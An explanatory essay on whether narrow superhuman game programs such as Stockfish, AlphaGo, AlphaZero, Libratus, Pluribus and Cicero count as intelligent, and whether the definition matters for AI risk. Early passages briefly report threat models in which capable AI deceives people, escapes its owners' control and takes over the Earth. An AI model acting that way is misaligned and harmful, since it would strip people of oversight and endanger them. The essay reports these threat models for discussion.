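# Does narrow superhuman performance count as intelligence, and does the definition matter for AI risk?

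## What the two questions ask

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that people use their minds to do. Some of these machines do one such thing better than any living person. The chess program Stockfish, for example, plays better than any human even on an old or cheap computer, but it can only play chess. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a program like that is intelligent. The disagreement has a practical side because people who warn about AI often speak of machines more intelligent than humans.

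The first question is whether success at a single task is a kind of intelligence. The second is whether any claim about the risks of AI depends on the answer. People tend to ask both together. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game programs with a preface from 2020, that audiences then wanted AI researchers to tell them whether computers had finally become intelligent and what this would mean for the future of the human race.

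An answer to one question need not settle the other. Someone can deny that any machine is intelligent and still fear what machines may do, or call Stockfish intelligent and see no danger in it. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare dangerous machines to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. They argue that if machines turned the surface of the Earth into their own infrastructure, everyone would die with or without a precise definition of intelligence.

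The definition starts to matter when an argument uses the word "intelligent" to infer one ability from another. Plaat describes how people watch a device do something for which a human would have to be very smart, conclude that the device is smart, and expect it to do well in other domains because a smart human would. Someone could reason this way from a win at Go to a machine that could outwit governments, but the argument holds only if the sense in which the Go program is "intelligent" implies ability beyond Go.

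Other claims name capabilities directly. A capability is something a system can do, however it does it and whether or not it understands. One example is the claim that a machine able to do research, write software and deceive people could escape its owners' control. That claim may be false, but a definition of intelligence will not refute it. It concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and humans can no longer stop or correct them.

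### Programs, networks and agents

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. People wrote all the instructions in early game programs, including the rules of thumb for judging a position. Most current AI relies instead on neural networks, which are programs made up of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights determine what the network computes, and they come from training rather than being written by hand. During training, the computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

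When developers have no examples with correct answers, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for those that work, so that it comes to favour them. In self-play, the program gains experience by playing against copies of itself, and wins and losses determine the reward.

Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. A typical chess position offers around 35 moves, so three moves by each side already make nearly two billion sequences, and no program can follow them all to the end of the game. A chess engine, a program that picks chess moves, instead stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached. It then works backwards from those scores, on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. The evaluation function, which assigns the scores, may be a set of handwritten rules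 or a neural network.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers first train it on a vast amount of writing, then train it further to give useful answers. Because people have written about nearly everything they do, a network that predicts their writing well can be used for translation, programming, chemistry questions and much else. Systems such as GPT-6 and Claude are built on language models.

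An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. Stockfish meets this definition because it chooses move after move to win at chess. Safety researchers usually use the term more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reserves "AI agent" for an AI that makes plans, copes with uncertain outcomes and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. Developers typically build one by giving a language model a memory and tools such as a web browser, and letting it work through a task step by step.

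### Narrow, general and superhuman

A narrow system is built or trained for one kind of task, while a general system handles many unrelated kinds. Stockfish is near the narrow end of this scale, and GPT-6 is much nearer the general end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives playing chess, ranking web search results and classifying animal species as examples of narrow AI. It counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models like it to other tasks, such as finding where a small molecule binds to a protein.

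Bengio and colleagues adopt that report's definition and class self-driving cars as narrow. Yet a car in city traffic meets far more varied situations than a protein predictor does, so one could also class it as more general. Either classification is defensible, depending on whether generality is measured by the number of jobs a system can be adapted to or by the variety of situations it can handle. Generality comes in degrees, so people have to choose where to draw any sharp line between narrow and general systems.

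A system's design also doesn't determine whether it is narrow. Most leading language models use a network design called the transformer. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a fairly small transformer, with 270 million adjustable numbers, to play chess, and that it reached grandmaster level without any search. Its training made it narrow. A general system can also be poor at a task that a narrow one has mastered. According to the same paper, no language model was known by April 2026 to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words.

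Superhuman means better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. Chess ratings show why the conditions matter. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results against one another; a beginner starts around 800 and a professional is around 2400. DeepMind's transformer was rated 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, and Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026 on a list that rates engines against other engines. Subtracting a human champion's rating from either figure would mean little, because the ratings come from different pools of opponents playing at different speeds. Stockfish is still superhuman, since it keeps its advantage over people even on weak hardware. But for systems closer to the human level, whether they count as superhuman can depend on the conditions.

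### Three accounts of intelligence and one chess engine

Anyone who calls Stockfish intelligent, or refuses to, has some account of intelligence in mind, even if only a vague one.

On the success account, intelligence is doing well at a task or reaching a goal, by whatever means. Bengio and colleagues define it as the "ability to accomplish goals", and narrow intelligence as that ability in a narrow domain, such as chess. They note that other authors use different, non-equivalent definitions, and that theirs only states how they use the words. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the term for capabilities, without specifying what produces them.

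On the inner-process account, intelligence depends on whether the right kind of process occurs inside a system, and results are at most evidence of it. Candidates for that process include understanding, reasoning and self-awareness. Plaat distinguishes behaving intelligently from being intelligent, and remarks that people generally credit machines only with intelligent behaviour.

On the learning account, intelligence lies in how widely a system can succeed or how quickly it learns something new, two distinct ideas that often appear together. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter emphasized breadth when they condensed some 70 published definitions into an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, emphasizes speed. He separates skill, which is how well a system does a given task now, from skill-acquisition efficiency, which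 is how much new skill it gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge, and he counts only the efficiency as intelligence. Everyday usage gives him some support. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts.

Stockfish gets a different verdict from each. Judged by success, it is plainly intelligent within chess, and more so than any person.

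If intelligence is judged by inner process, whether Stockfish counts as intelligent depends on which process is required. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second, far more than any human player can. If intelligence requires self-awareness or a grasp of what a game is, nothing in that search seems to qualify. But human players also look ahead in their heads, and someone who believes that thinking about chess consists of calculating moves and judging positions could call Stockfish intelligent. I think most people who hold an inner-process account would say it isn't, though the account alone doesn't require that answer.

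Stockfish does badly when judged by learning. It plays only chess and a close variant, Fischer Random Chess, in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled order. If a user gives version 19 an invalid position, it prints an error message and shuts down. It also learns slowly. Its developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, which they had scored with the help of another engine, Leela Chess Zero. A person who studied a new position every second, sixteen hours a day for fifty years, would get through about one billion.

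Chollet explains why skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a human. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with a general ability that would have been useful for many other things. A program can become skilled in a different way, because its makers can give it as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge and training data. Admirers of such programs sometimes complain that critics change the standard for intelligence each time a machine masters something new. In Chollet's view, that complaint confuses a process with its product, and the intelligence involved is that of the researchers who made the engine. A defender of the success account can reply that the engine beats its opponent either way, and that how it got the skill is a separate question from whether it has it. The two sides can disagree about this even if they agree on every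 fact about Stockfish.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

For decades the programs that beat people were narrow, and the argument was mostly about them. General systems now do much that once needed specialised ones. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a single model that helps solve open problems in mathematics, writes software and fills in tax forms. OpenAI reports that it scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in the series that Chollet began to measure learning rather than stored skill. When the company released a successor in November, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the new model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). His remark treats intelligence as something a system can have one domain at a time. Specialised programs still do better at some tasks. For *StarSkirmish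 Bench v0.2* (2026), McPheeters gave general models an hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra's programs did best among these, but won only 7 percent of their games against three of the strongest programs written by humans.

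## How programs came to beat every human at chess and Go

### Look-ahead and evaluation

The basic design of a chess program comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon chose chess partly because people generally believed that skilful play requires thinking. He wrote that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that mechanical thinking is possible or to narrow what they mean by "thinking".

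Shannon estimated that chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play, so even a machine that checked a million of them a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. He therefore proposed searching only a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula, a method that engines still use.

Shannon's formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king gets 200, so no other advantage can outweigh losing it. Each badly placed pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth of a point. The program adds up White's points and subtracts Black's. Suppose White has an extra knight, Black has an extra pawn, and White has one more bad pawn but six more available moves. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, in White's favour. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration, and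 some of its numbers were his rough guesses.

The program then works backwards by the minimax rule, under which White picks the highest score and Black the lowest. In Shannon's example White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the move that leads to +1.

Shannon expected a program that examined every move to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean scoring about a billion positions, which would take over a quarter of an hour at a million positions a second, and the program would still miss anything that happened on the fourth move. Human experts consider far fewer positions. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, one chess master considered 44 before choosing a move. Shannon therefore preferred a selective program that would follow checks and captures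 many moves ahead and ignore pointless moves.

### Alpha-beta pruning and Deep Blue

Programmers later found a way to skip most positions without changing the result. The table below uses the three outcomes from Shannon's example, but the scores for the individual replies are invented.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Outcome for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +5 | +3 | +1 |
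| B | −7 | skipped | skipped | −7 or worse |
| C | +4 | −6 | skipped | −6 or worse |

Examining move A shows that White can get at least +1. Black's first reply to move B holds White to −7, so B is worth at most −7 to White. That is worse than A, so the program can skip Black's other two replies. For move C, it has to examine two replies before it can stop. With this method, called alpha-beta pruning, the program scores six positions instead of nine and still chooses A.

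The savings grow quickly with depth. If the program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta pruning would let it score only about 86,000 of the nearly two billion positions possible after three moves by each side. A program doesn't know the best move in advance, so engines use a shallow search to decide the order of moves for a deeper one (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy*, pruning made the exhaustive approach that Shannon had rejected very successful from the 1970s on.

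In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It typically examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credit the victory to specialised chess chips, many processors working in parallel, deeper search along critical lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. People supplied the chess knowledge in that evaluation function, as Shannon had in his. Plaat, who worked on programs of the same design for his thesis, remembers wondering whether intelligence could be so simple.

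### Why Go was harder

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 possible moves in a typical Go position and about 150 moves in a game, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. At 250 choices per move, three moves by each side can produce about 244 trillion sequences.

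Evaluating Go positions was at least as big an obstacle. All stones are alike, so counting them reveals little about who is ahead. A group of stones may be safe or doomed depending on a fight that will take dozens of moves to play out, and nobody managed to write a good formula for telling which.

In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which scored positions without a formula. The program played many partly random games from a position to the end, averaged the results, and spent more time on moves that had done well. Plaat recalls that this shocked researchers used to minimax, because it deliberately left some moves unexamined. It worked much better than minimax in Go, but for years the best Go programs still played at the level of strong amateurs.

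### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position.

DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from games on a Go website, until it could predict the human player's move 57 percent of the time. The best earlier program had managed 44 percent. The network then played against older versions of itself and received a reward for winning. Without looking ahead, the improved network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move.

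The value network learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Earlier, when Silver and colleagues used many positions from the same game, the network memorised who won instead of learning to judge positions.

The search builds up a tree of positions, one simulation at a time. A simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest total of

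Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and "total visits" is the sum of N over all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Q is higher for moves that have done well so far, while the rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried.

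Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from some position. Move A has 79 of them, an average of 0.52 and a probability of 0.60, so its total is 0.52 + 0.075 = 0.595. Move B has 19 visits, an average of 0.45 and a probability of 0.35, so its total is 0.45 + 0.175 = 0.625. The search tries B next, although A has the better average. Each visit to B shrinks its bonus, and if B's average stays the same, the search returns to A after visiting B five more times.

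When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program evaluates it and uses the result to update the average value of each move that led there. AlphaGo evaluated positions by combining the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played out to the end. After the last simulation, the program plays the move that the simulations tried most often.

Averaging suits neural networks because their evaluations contain errors. Silver and colleagues point out in their chess paper that these errors tend to cancel out in an average, whereas minimax can carry the largest error in the tree up to the final decision.

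In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. That version ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, yet it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later used 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. In January 2017 another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, and later that year AlphaGo beat the champion Ke Jie. Nobody has since seriously claimed that people are better at ordinary Go, although researchers have found odd tactics that people can use to beat strong programs.

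### One cycle of self-play

AlphaGo had started from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe a training cycle that works like this:

1. The current best network plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, and it chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one.
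2. For each position, the computer stores the share of visits that each move received and, once the game is over, who won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit shares and its value estimate comes closer to the actual result.
4. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the current best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent.

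The adjustment in step 3 reduces the quantity (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty for large weights. The network's estimate of the result is v, and the real result is z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network estimated 0.2 for a player who went on to win, (z − v)² is 0.8², or 0.64. The network's move probabilities are p, and the search's visit shares are π. The term −π·log p gets smaller as p gets closer to π.

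Google DeepMind (2017) describes the program as its own teacher. It can teach itself because a search guided by its network usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to imitate the search, which improves the next search and gives the network better moves to imitate.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs while the older version used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

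AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences that human players use, and later chose some new ones over them. It learned some things in a different order from humans. Ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day of training.

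### One algorithm and three games

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's games and 16 newer ones to train its networks (*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, 2018). Training took nine hours for chess, twelve for shogi and thirteen days for Go. After four hours of chess training, AlphaZero played better than the Stockfish of the time.

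DeepMind then played AlphaZero against Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. An earlier match of 100 games, in which AlphaZero lost none, had been less convincing because both programs had exactly one minute per move and Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. For the 2018 paper, DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves, and AlphaZero won those matches too.

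AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It is therefore harder to dismiss as brute calculation than Deep Blue was, though it still searched far more positions in one second than de Groot's chess master considered for a whole move.

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of each game but no human games and no advice on strategy. In a board game, the rules are enough for a program to work out exactly what position follows from any move, recognise when the game is over and score it without error, so it can practise as much as the hardware allows. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. A surgeon or a diplomat has no perfect simulator to practise in, and their mistakes can do harm. AlphaZero's success is therefore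 weak evidence about how well the same method would do in such work.

DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game. The chess network can't play Go and would have to be retrained from scratch to learn it. The algorithm is therefore more general than any player it produces, so calling AlphaZero "general" is ambiguous unless it's clear whether the term refers to the algorithm or a trained player.

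### What a rating gap means

The Elo scale turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings can each expect to score 50 points from 100 games. A rating lead of 200 raises the stronger player's expected score to 76, a lead of 400 to 91 and a lead of 800 to 99.

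Draws can make a one-sided match look close on the Elo scale. AlphaZero's 155 wins and 839 draws against Stockfish gave it 574.5 points out of 1,000, a lead of only about 52 Elo points, although AlphaZero won nearly 26 games for each one it lost.

### Today's engines, with and without search

Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes version 17 as still relying on alpha-beta pruning, with a network to help evaluate positions. The network is small and fast. Since a move changes only a few squares, the engine can update the network's first layer without recalculating the whole layer.

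Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, uses AlphaZero's method, and volunteers supply the computing power to train it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* lists Leela's April 2026 rating as 3444 and Stockfish's as 3652. By the formula above, Stockfish should score about 77 points in 100 games against Leela.

A network can also play without search, by rating each legal move in the current position and choosing the best. The DeepMind transformer that reached grandmaster level plays this way. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues describe its training in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave them 15 billion examples. The network can't play well just by memorising these, because almost every new game soon reaches positions it has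 never seen.

They also held a tournament among several engines, in which each pair played 400 games. The ratings below apply only within that tournament. AlphaZero and Leela ran 400 simulations per move when they searched.

| Player | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's transformer | 2299 | does not search |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | not tested | 2935 |

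In chess, search added over 400 Elo points to both AlphaZero and Leela, enough to score more than 90% in games against the same network without search. The difference was larger in Go, where Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Even without search, it was rated close to the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, at 3,144.

The transformer's skill still depends on search, because the estimates it learned to imitate came from Stockfish's look-ahead. Producing those estimates would have taken a single computer about 24 years. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Ruoss and colleagues as compressing a search program into a network rather than trying to build the strongest player. A network from that paper recognised a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break down, and found the only move that would save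 the game.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a more recent Leela network, BT4, also plays at grandmaster level without search, and that it beat a human rated over 2100 by five games to nil. That result alone doesn't show grandmaster strength, since many masters below that level could do the same.

### How far ahead of people the engines are

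The highest human rating in ordinary chess is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Stockfish's rating of 3652 is 770 points higher. If both ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score a little over one point in 100 games against Stockfish, probably from two or three draws.

Stockfish's and Carlsen's ratings aren't on the same scale, so comparing them directly could give a large error. For example, DeepMind's transformer was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess, nearly 600 points below its rating against humans there. Even if the real gap between Stockfish and Carlsen were half the difference in their ratings, Carlsen could expect to score only about 10 points in 100 games.

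The transformer was competitive with strong humans in fast games, but in a tournament that rated both programs within the same group of players, its rating was 636 points below Stockfish's. That gap implies it would score about 2.5 points in 100 games against Stockfish. The best humans are stronger than the transformer at fast chess and would probably score somewhat better, but not nearly well enough to win a match.

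In Go, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 1,446 points above that of the program that beat Lee Sedol. Taken literally, this means the older program would win about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero. The ratings come mostly from games between closely related programs, which may exaggerate the gap, but even the older program had beaten one of the best human players.

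## Poker, Diplomacy and protein folding, and whether "superhuman" fits them

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board. Poker players hide their cards, Diplomacy players negotiate in private with rivals who may betray them, and predicting the shape of a protein isn't a contest against anyone. Programs do well at all three, but researchers had to find new methods, and it is harder to say whether the results are superhuman.

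### Why hidden cards rule out chess-style search

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages. Players bet before the first shared cards appear and again after each stage. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it. If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the pot. Otherwise, the best five-card hand wins. In the no-limit version, players can bet any amount up to all their chips on the table.

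A chess engine can score a position without considering how the players might have acted in other positions. That doesn't work in poker, because the value of a bet depends on how the opponent interprets it. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate the problem with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player secretly chooses first. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all score zero, so the program could always play rock. An opponent who notices this can win every round by playing paper.

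Poker players face the same danger. If they bet only with excellent hands, their opponents will learn to fold, so they must sometimes bluff by betting with a weak hand. Suppose the pot holds $100, a player bets another $100 on the last round, and the opponent has a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling risks $100 to win $200, so the opponent breaks even by calling if a third of such bets are bluffs. The opponent should always fold if bluffs are less frequent than that, and always call if they are more frequent. A poker program therefore has to choose probabilities for its moves and balance them across all the hands it might hold.

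### Equilibrium strategies and regret

Programs for two-player poker aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, picking each option a third of the time. In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats. Such a player can't win on average at rock-paper-scissors either, but in poker they profit from many of the mistakes human opponents make, without having to detect them.

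A program can approach an equilibrium by regret matching. After each round, it calculates each option's regret, which is how much more that option would have won than the one it played, given the opponent's choice. It adds these regrets to running totals, then picks each option with a probability proportional to its total. It treats negative totals as zero, and if no total is positive, it picks each option with equal probability. In the table below, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each group of numbers is in the order rock, paper, scissors. The first two rounds come from *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013), and the third continues that example.

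| Round | Probabilities | What happens | Regrets added | New totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock loses to paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | Scissors loses to rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Paper loses to scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |

In round 1, paper would have tied, which is 1 better than losing, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The program therefore never plays rock in round 2. After round 3 the totals are equal, but the next win or loss will make them unequal again. The probabilities for single rounds keep changing sharply, but if both players use the method, their average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium. After three rounds the average is still far from it, at 17 percent rock, 39 percent paper and 44 percent scissors.

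Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies this idea to games with many moves, keeping separate totals for every decision point. A decision point takes in all the situations that look the same to the player, with the same private cards, shared cards and bets so far. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program adds to an action's regret

(chance that the cards and the opponent's moves lead here) × (average winnings from the action − average winnings from the current strategy)

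If that chance is 10 percent, and calling would win $6 on average where the current strategy wins $2, the regret for not calling grows by $0.40. The chance leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach this point (Nebel and Mattmüller, *Game Theory*, University of Freiburg lecture slides). The program can work out what would have happened after a different move because it plays against copies of itself and has their strategies. In two-player poker, the average strategy again approaches an equilibrium.

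### Libratus and two-player poker

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, plays no-limit Texas hold'em against a single opponent. That game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for CFR to visit. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe shrinking the game by letting the program consider only some bet sizes and by grouping similar hands. The grouping reduced 2.4 billion possibilities in the final betting round to 1.25 million groups. CFR then produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which they call the blueprint.

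From the third betting round on, Libratus computes a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand as it plays. It can't treat the rest of the hand as a separate game, because the opponent might exploit a strategy that ignores how the players reached that point. Libratus therefore solves a modified game in which the opponent, whatever cards they hold, can either play on or take what those cards are worth under the blueprint. A good solution gives the opponent little or no reason to play on, so the new strategy should be about as safe as the blueprint or safer.

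Libratus runs the same calculation when an opponent bets an amount that the blueprint doesn't include. In a small version of poker, Brown and Sandholm found that a program that recalculated would lose over 90 percent less to a perfect opponent than one that rounded such bets to the nearest familiar size. Each night during its match against humans, Libratus also computed replies to a few of the unfamiliar bet sizes they had used most.

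In January 2017, four professionals who specialised in two-player poker played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days, sharing $200,000 in prize money according to their results. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, which came to over $1.7 million in play money at the match's stakes. (The big blind is a bet that one player has to make before seeing any cards.) Brown and Sandholm calculate a probability of 0.0002 for such a result arising by luck, if the hands were independent. They weren't quite independent, since both sides adapted during the match, but Libratus also beat each of the four individually.

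Published figures for the computing Libratus needed differ. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* gives 19 million core hours for calculating the strategy, where a core hour is one processor core working for an hour. The centre's later article *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* gives around 15 million. Communications of the ACM reports about 25 million, including play and the nightly updates.

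### Pluribus and the six-player game

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, and players who each work out a different one can end up next to each other. CFR also loses its guarantee of finding an equilibrium. For Pluribus, their six-player poker program, Brown and Sandholm instead set the practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals.

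Pluribus has a blueprint too, but six players create too many possibilities for it to calculate to the end of the hand as Libratus did. It looks a limited distance ahead, then allows each player four ways to continue: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. A plan that works against only one of these will score badly, much as always playing rock does against someone who can switch to paper. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold before it acts on the one it has.

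Training Pluribus took eight days and 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 to rent. The program ran on two processors during play, far fewer than AlphaGo used.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats: one copy of the program against five professionals, drawn each day from a group of 13, and five copies against one professional. Each of these professionals had won over $1 million at poker. Facebook AI (2019), which worked on Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, later added a test against Linus Loeliger, who is widely considered the best in the world at this kind of poker. The win rates below are in big blinds per 100 hands and are corrected for luck, for example by subtracting from the winnings of a player who was dealt strong cards.

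| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Darren Elias | 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The standard error indicates how far luck is likely to have moved a result. In the main test, a program that only broke even in the long run would do this well about 3 times in 100. That is decent evidence that the program was better than its opponents, though much weaker than the evidence for Libratus. Elias and Ferguson together lost by 3.2, with a standard error of 1.5, which also suggests the program was better. Loeliger's result is compatible with anything from a small advantage for him to a loss of about 2.5.

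Facebook AI uses "superhuman" to mean that a program beats human opponents in the long run, including elite professionals, and Pluribus probably meets that standard. If the word means better than the best human, the Loeliger test doesn't settle whether Pluribus qualifies.

Whether human opponents have time to adapt also matters. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, but that people learned to beat them with practice. In the main Pluribus test, the professionals kept the same aliases throughout, so everyone could study everyone else's play. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days. Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was mixing its moves at random, which human players also try to do but can't do reliably. Pluribus also often opened a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous round, a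 play conventionally considered a mistake.

### How Cicero played Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom runs a European power on the eve of the First World War. The first to control more than half of the map's 34 "supply centres" wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all reveal their orders at once. One player's army or fleet can support another player's attack, so players do better with allies than alone, but they don't have to keep their promises.

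Self-play is a poor teacher for this game. Copies of a program can develop customs that work well among themselves and baffle people. If they learned to negotiate from nothing, they would almost certainly not end up speaking English. For Cicero, Meta therefore combined a language model with a planner and based both on records of human games. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they work together:

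1. The planner predicts what every player will do, using the board and Cicero's conversations with them, and chooses Cicero's own orders.
2. It passes the language model a pair of plans, one for Cicero and one for the player it is writing to. The second is a move that the planner considers likely and that would help Cicero.
3. The language model writes a message to fit those plans. If they involve moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, it might ask for that support.
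4. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much.
5. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, the planner recalculates.

The language model was trained on nearly 13 million messages between human players. Experts judged that 93 percent of its unfiltered messages fitted the plan and that 37 percent were notably good compared with an average player's.

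To predict a player's move, the planner weighs what would benefit that player against what people usually do. It repeatedly sets the probability of each move in proportion to

τ × e^(Q/λ)

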